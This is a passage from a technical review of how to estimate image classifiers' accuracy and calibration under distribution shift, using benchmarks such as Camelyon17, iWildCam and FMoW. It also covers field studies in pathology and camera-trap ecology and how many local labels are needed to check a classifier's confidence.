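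Kim and colleagues link the stronger lines to the Gaussian model. They compared the features of clean and noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. Before adaptation, the class means had an average cosine similarity of 0.69, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Adaptation with new batch statistics raised this to 0.99 and made the covariances more alike. Most of the remaining difference was a change of scale, which is the model's condition for a line. They checked this only for Gaussian noise, so it does not establish why the lines improved on tissue patches.

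A strong linear trend does not mean high accuracy. On ImageNet-C pictures with shot noise, the adapted networks followed a line but were about 40 percentage points less accurate than on clean pictures. The estimate also applies only to the adapted network, so a hospital that keeps using the original learns nothing about its accuracy. A hospital that does adapt the network needs some data from the old sources. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, 1% of that data was enough for the agreement line to beat the other estimators.

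### Wider tests in 2025 and 2026

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimators on 29 datasets. It scored how well each estimator ranks a set of networks by accuracy on the new data, from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. COT, which is not among the methods above, compares the predicted class probabilities on new data with the true class frequencies in old data.

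| Test data | ATC | DoC | Agreement line | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.80 |

On Camelyon17, DoC and the agreement line tended to rank the worse networks higher. COT probably succeeded there largely because the benchmark's classes are balanced, so a network that predicts tumour for much more or less than half the patches must be making mistakes. At a real hospital with a different share of tumour, comparing predictions with an even split could make a good network look bad.

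Yu and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. ATC ranks networks just as well on FMoW as on CIFAR-10-C, and nearly all ten methods did well on NICO++, a set of photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds. A method can also rank networks well without estimating the size of their error accurately, since one whose estimates are 20 points too high for every network can still rank them perfectly.

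For a hospital, underestimating a classifier's error is more dangerous than overestimating it. In *ODD* (2025), which covers FMoW and several other datasets, ATC's estimated error was at least as high as the true error in only 20% to 29% of cases. In the rest, ATC underestimated the error by 8 to 10 points on average.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares ATC with a single threshold and with a separate threshold for each class. On the hardest natural shift, ATC's error was 35.6 points with a single threshold and 27.4 with one per class. Separate thresholds also helped on some other tasks, but on a task where the error was already small, they raised it from 2.9 to 3.6 points.

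### Whether a method can warn of its own failure

The agreement line can be checked without labels. If the agreements do not lie on a line, the accuracies probably don't either, and the developer should distrust the estimate. Baek and colleagues found an $R^2$ for agreement of 0.995 on FMoW but only 0.42 on iWildCam and 0.23 on Camelyon17, and the check was correct on all three datasets. They point out that the other methods have no comparable check.

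The check is fairly crude, though. On CIFAR-10.2, another new test set for CIFAR-10, agreement had an $R^2$ of 0.996, but the estimates were wrong by 3.9 points because the two lines had different slopes. On iWildCam, Kim and colleagues found a weak linear fit before adaptation but an average error of only 2.8 points. The proof by Garg and colleagues also implies that no such check can be complete. If all the networks learned the same misleading background clue, they could agree on wrong predictions at a new camera.

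*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a classifier's own outputs become unreliable under shift, so it also uses a foundation model's predictions. This helps only where the foundation model makes different mistakes from the classifier. *Suitability Filter* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a classifier is suitable for a user's unlabelled data, and evaluates it on FMoW. The test's guarantee depends on estimates of calibration error, which the paper acknowledges are hard to obtain in practice.

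A small labelled sample avoids these assumptions. If a classifier is right on 70% of patches at a new hospital, an accuracy estimate from 100 randomly chosen, labelled patches has a standard error of 4.6 points and an average absolute error of about 3.7. Without adaptation, estimates from the agreement line were off by 5.5 points on Camelyon17 in one study and 13.5 in the other. The 100 patches should come from many slides, because the classifier's errors tend to cluster within slides.

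## What the results say about classifiers in use

The calibration errors reported for Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW were measured on test sets that researchers selected and arranged. A hospital or conservation project has different data and makes different decisions, so the same classifier may deserve more trust or less trust there. Recent studies of classifiers at new hospitals and camera sites provide a partial check on whether the benchmark results hold in use.

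### Shifts selected for the damage they do

WILDS leaves out shifts that barely lower a standard model's performance, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a new data source lowers performance. Koh and colleagues left out BDD100K, a dataset of driving images, for example. They trained a network to identify the kinds of object in each image, and its performance barely changed with the weather, time or place. Earlier work on the same images had found drops for networks that locate or outline objects, so the size of the drop depends on the task as well as the change of source.

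Selecting shifts for low accuracy probably affects calibration too, because networks tend to be overconfident on such shifts. Camelyon17 adds to this effect by using the most unusual-looking hospital for testing. That hospital is also the only test hospital, and Koh and colleagues warn developers not to overfit to it, because performance can vary substantially between domains.

### From single pictures to decisions

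Camelyon17 tests classifiers on patches, half of which contain tumour, but a pathologist assesses a whole slide, where tumour may be rare or absent. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a classifier would raise about 100 false alarms on a normal slide cut into 10,000 patches. If the software reported the highest patch probability as the slide's probability, nearly every large normal slide would look suspicious. The software needs a better rule for combining patches, and good calibration on patches does not guarantee good calibration on slides.

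iWildCam scores each photograph separately, whereas ecologists usually want one answer for each visit by an animal and can combine all the photographs in a burst. They also commonly run a detector first, which finds the animal and passes only a crop of it to the classifier. Cropping removes much of the background, the clue that probably misleads iWildCam networks at new cameras.

### How much information ten slides contain

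The 85,054 test patches in Camelyon17 come from only ten slides. Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scan, so a network that misreads one is more likely to misread others. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a network's being right on one patch and on another from the same slide. With $n$ patches in total and $m$ per slide, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

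For example, if $\rho$ is 0.1, the denominator is about 851, and the 85,054 patches are as informative about average accuracy as 100 independent ones. Cutting more patches from the same slides would not help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed the number of slides divided by $\rho$, which here is 10/0.1 = 100. If $\rho$ were 0.01, the effective sample size would be about 990.

At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 0.16 percentage points for 85,054 independent patches and 4.6 points for 100. Signed ECE is also an average over patches, so its uncertainty is similar. Suppose two methods have signed ECEs of −12% and −8% on these slides. The same slides tend to be hard for both, which makes the comparison more precise. But even with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the 4-point difference would have a standard error of 2.9 points. Ten other slides from the same hospital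 could well reverse the ranking. Training with more random seeds doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run is tested on the same ten slides.

Clustering also inflates ordinary ECE, because each confidence bin draws on only ten slides. With $\rho = 0.1$, a classifier that is perfectly calibrated over all the hospital's slides would still show an average gap of about 2.4 points in a bin at confidence 0.9. The lowest ECEs quoted earlier for this hospital were 1.8%, 2.1% and 2.4%. These differences are too small to justify choosing one method over another, but a difference as large as 17.3% versus 2.1% is probably real.

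### Pathology classifiers at other hospitals

A recent study of brain tumours provides good evidence that confidence can respond to a change of hospital. Jin, Shmatko and colleagues (2026), in *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model*, trained a classifier to assign whole slides to one of 102 tumour subtypes, with a molecular test as the reference. The training slides came from Heidelberg, and the main external test used 1,796 slides from nine cohorts in seven countries. Predictions with a confidence above 0.5 counted as high-confidence:

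| | Heidelberg | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 68% |
| Share of high-confidence predictions | 70% | 55% |
| Accuracy of high-confidence predictions | 88% | 87% |
| Accuracy of low-confidence predictions | 46% | 45% |

Overall accuracy fell by 7 points, but accuracy within each confidence group hardly changed. Even if it had not changed at all, the larger share of low-confidence predictions would have lowered overall accuracy to 69%. Lower confidence therefore signaled nearly all of the drop. This differs from the benchmark results, most clearly from those for FMoW's worst region, where a single network's confidence gave almost no sign of the drop in accuracy.

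Comparing accuracy with confidence in only two groups is a coarse test of calibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within each group. Jin and colleagues report that accuracy matched or exceeded confidence in both groups across the separate cohorts, which suggests mild underconfidence. But their main comparison leaves out slides with an unclear molecular result, which may be harder to classify. They also ran the classifier alongside routine diagnosis for ten months, and 120 of its 133 high-confidence predictions agreed with the final diagnosis. That trial took place in Heidelberg, so it tested the classifier on later patients but not at a new hospital.

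The classifier builds on a pathology foundation model, and pretrained models were also better calibrated under shift in the comparison of 420 networks. But the classifier differs from the Camelyon17 networks in many other ways, so its good result cannot be attributed to pretraining alone.

A skin-cancer study comes closer to the benchmark pattern. *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* reports results for slides from the developers' own hospital and two others:

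| | Own hospital | Helsinki | Radboud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 228 | 80 | 316 |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| Tumour slides found | 99.1% | 87.8% | 80.7% |
| Normal slides classified correctly | 93.9% | 92.3% | 99.0% |

At Radboud, the classifier missed many more tumours but raised fewer false alarms. Its tumour scores were probably too low there, as happened with the variational Gaussian process on Camelyon17. Overall accuracy fell by only 4 points, so it would understate the danger to patients. Adding a constant to the tumour logit might correct much of the problem, but temperature scaling would not.

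Sometimes correcting a classifier's probabilities cannot make it useful. *Breast Cancer Hormone Receptor Status Determination from H&E-Stained Biopsy Images* describes a test at a Japanese hospital that used a different scanner. For the receptor HER2, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. It could be well calibrated only by predicting the local rate of HER2-positive tumours for practically every patient, which is useless for diagnosis. The AUROCs for the other two receptors were 0.70 and 0.75, also lower than in the internal test.

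### Camera-trap classifiers at new sites

In *Being confident in confidence scores*, Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2024) measured calibration on photographs from the Pyrenees, the Alps and Portugal. They trained five network designs on cropped images of animals from other European projects, mainly in France. According to their 2023 preprint, the ECE on the Portuguese photographs was 2.4% for ConvNeXt, 5.0% for a Swin Transformer and 34.3% for MobileNet, a network small enough to run inside a camera. A good network can therefore have a low calibration error at a new site without any correction.

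Most of the networks were somewhat overconfident, as in the benchmarks. For the more accurate ones, the best temperature was nearly the same in all three areas, and a single shared temperature reduced ECE by an average of 38% across all five networks. Dussert and colleagues chose that temperature using the test photographs, so the 38% is optimistic. But that choice doesn't affect how similar the best temperatures were, and the similarity agrees with the iWildCam result that a temperature fitted at old cameras is nearly good enough for new ones. The crops include only animals that the detector found, so the errors exclude animals it missed.

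The rule for combining the photographs in a burst also affects calibration. Suppose the fox logit exceeds the dog logit by 4 in two frames, and the dog logit exceeds the fox logit by 1 in a third. Averaging the three probabilities gives a fox probability of 0.74, while averaging the logits first gives 0.91. Dussert and colleagues found that both rules improved accuracy, but averaging probabilities left the networks clearly underconfident. Averaging logits gave the lowest ECE, 1.17% on average. Taking the most confident frame led to overconfidence.

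This may help explain an unusual result from Uganda. Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues (2026), in *DeepForestVisionV2*, tested a classifier for African forest animals on about 19,000 field videos, averaging the class scores over frames. The classifier had an ECE of 17% and was underconfident at most confidence levels. The highest confidence bin contained only six predictions, so a user who acted only on predictions in that bin would ignore almost every animal. This underconfidence is the opposite of the benchmark pattern, but it is weak evidence about new sites. The project that supplied the test videos had also supplied about two thirds of the training videos, and the training used label smoothing, which also lowers confidence.

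Other evaluations of camera-trap classifiers measure accuracy. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared four available models on 31,131 photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA, which combines a detector with a regional classifier, identified the correct species in 90.1% of cases, compared with 53.0% for SpeciesNet, a global model. Two detectors trained on the same regional data as DeepFaune-SSA, but without a separate classifier, reached about 55% and detected no animal in about a quarter of the photographs. The choice of pipeline can therefore affect accuracy far more than the choice of training method does on iWildCam.

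A classifier can have low accuracy because it is appropriately cautious, so SpeciesNet's low score does not show that it was overconfident. It named a species in only 57% of photographs and was right in 93.6% of those. In most of the others it gave a broader label, such as "mammal", which Fergus counted as an error because it would not trigger an alert for a particular species.

Fergus calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole camera sites, or bursts where the site was unknown. Comparing these with the intervals for independent photographs gives an estimate of the effective sample size on real data:

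| Model | 95% interval, independent photographs | 95% interval, whole sites | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | ±0.4 points | ±0.7 points | about 7,000 |
| SpeciesNet | ±0.6 points | ±2.7 points | about 1,300 |

Both rows use the same 27,678 photographs, but the effective sample is much smaller for SpeciesNet, probably because its errors are concentrated in certain places. In the Malawian woodland, for example, its accuracy was only 34%. The effect of clustering therefore depends on the classifier as well as the data, and it matters most when a model fails at particular sites.

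The test set contained no empty frames, so it does not show how many false alarms to expect. False alarms matter because projects can act on the output automatically. The alert software that Fergus describes uses a default confidence threshold of 0.50. Since September 2026, a Kenyan project has used its elephant alerts to open a valve on a water supply. The accuracy figures do not measure how often a detection just above the threshold is correct.

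### Satellite images where labels are scarce

Field evidence on confidence is hardest to find for land use. None of the 152 papers in the earlier survey of satellite models reported a calibration measure. The closest comparison is PovertyMap, another WILDS dataset, in which a network estimates household wealth from satellite images of countries absent from the training data. Koh and colleagues calculated the correlation between estimated and measured wealth separately for urban and rural areas and reported the lower one. It was 0.60 when the training data included the test countries and 0.45 when they did not. This is consistent with the FMoW results, in which satellite models can do badly in places with little training data. However, PovertyMap was also selected as a benchmark for its large drop in performance, and its networks predict a number and give no class confidence. The severe overconfidence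 in FMoW's worst region is therefore a reason to check a land-use model's confidence by region before using it, but it can't be used to estimate how overconfident that model will be.

Koh and colleagues note that many poor countries lack measurements of wealth because field surveys are expensive. Local checks may therefore be most expensive in the places that need them most.

### What to measure locally, and with how many labels

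Someone who wants to rely on a classifier's confidence should first measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy on local cases. If accuracy is about 85%, measuring this gap to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 196$$

independent labelled cases. Measuring it to within 2 points takes about 1,225. If several patches come from each slide, the number grows with clustering. With $\rho = 0.1$, a precision of 5 points requires:

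| Patches labelled per slide | Slides | Total patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 5 | 55 | 275 |
| 20 | 29 | 580 |
| 100 | 22 | 2,200 |

Even with unlimited patches per slide, the hospital would need 20 slides, twice as many as in the Camelyon17 test set. The same calculation applies to camera traps, with cameras in place of slides. A few photographs from each of 50 cameras are much more informative than hundreds from each of five. The analyst should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole slides, patients or cameras. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which evaluates a classifier for British wildlife, resamples whole contributors.

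A random sample contains few of the predictions that matter most. If the classifier labels 5% of patches as tumour, 196 random patches include only about ten tumour predictions. If nine of those are right, the true share of tumour predictions that are correct could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. It is better to sample a few hundred predictions of each class separately, then weight the results by how common each prediction is. Sampling this way also shows when the two classes have opposite errors, which cancel out in an average.

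Measuring how many tumours a classifier misses requires the most labelling. If the classifier finds about 90% of tumour slides, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 slides with tumour. If 5% of slides contain tumour, the hospital would have to label about 2,800 consecutive slides to get that many, so using confirmed cases from its archive is more practical. In the skin-cancer study, the 80 slides from Helsinki gave an interval from 74.5% to 94.7% for the share of tumours found, which is too wide for most safety decisions.

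A camera-trap project can check its alerts with little extra work, because people look at many of them anyway. These checks measure how often an alert is right but not how many animals the system missed, so the project also needs to label some photographs that raised no alert. Labels also contain mistakes. In a review of 500 training images for *DeepFaune New England*, five labelled as animals were empty. An error rate of 1% is enough to distort a calibration check at confidences near 99%.

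A few hundred labels are too few to estimate ECE reliably, but they may be enough to fit a single temperature or a constant for one class if they come from many slides or cameras and the developer holds some out to test the result.

Some corrections need less local information. *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* describes a model that predicts the result of a genomic test. At each new hospital, its developers estimated the local average result from ordinary clinical records and used that estimate to rescale the predictions. This can correct an error that affects all patients alike, but not one confined to badly stained slides or a particular group of patients.

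A local check also goes out of date, and a gradual decline like the one on FMoW is easy to miss. A hospital should repeat the check when it changes its stain or scanner, and a camera-trap project should repeat it when it moves to a new habitat or the season changes.
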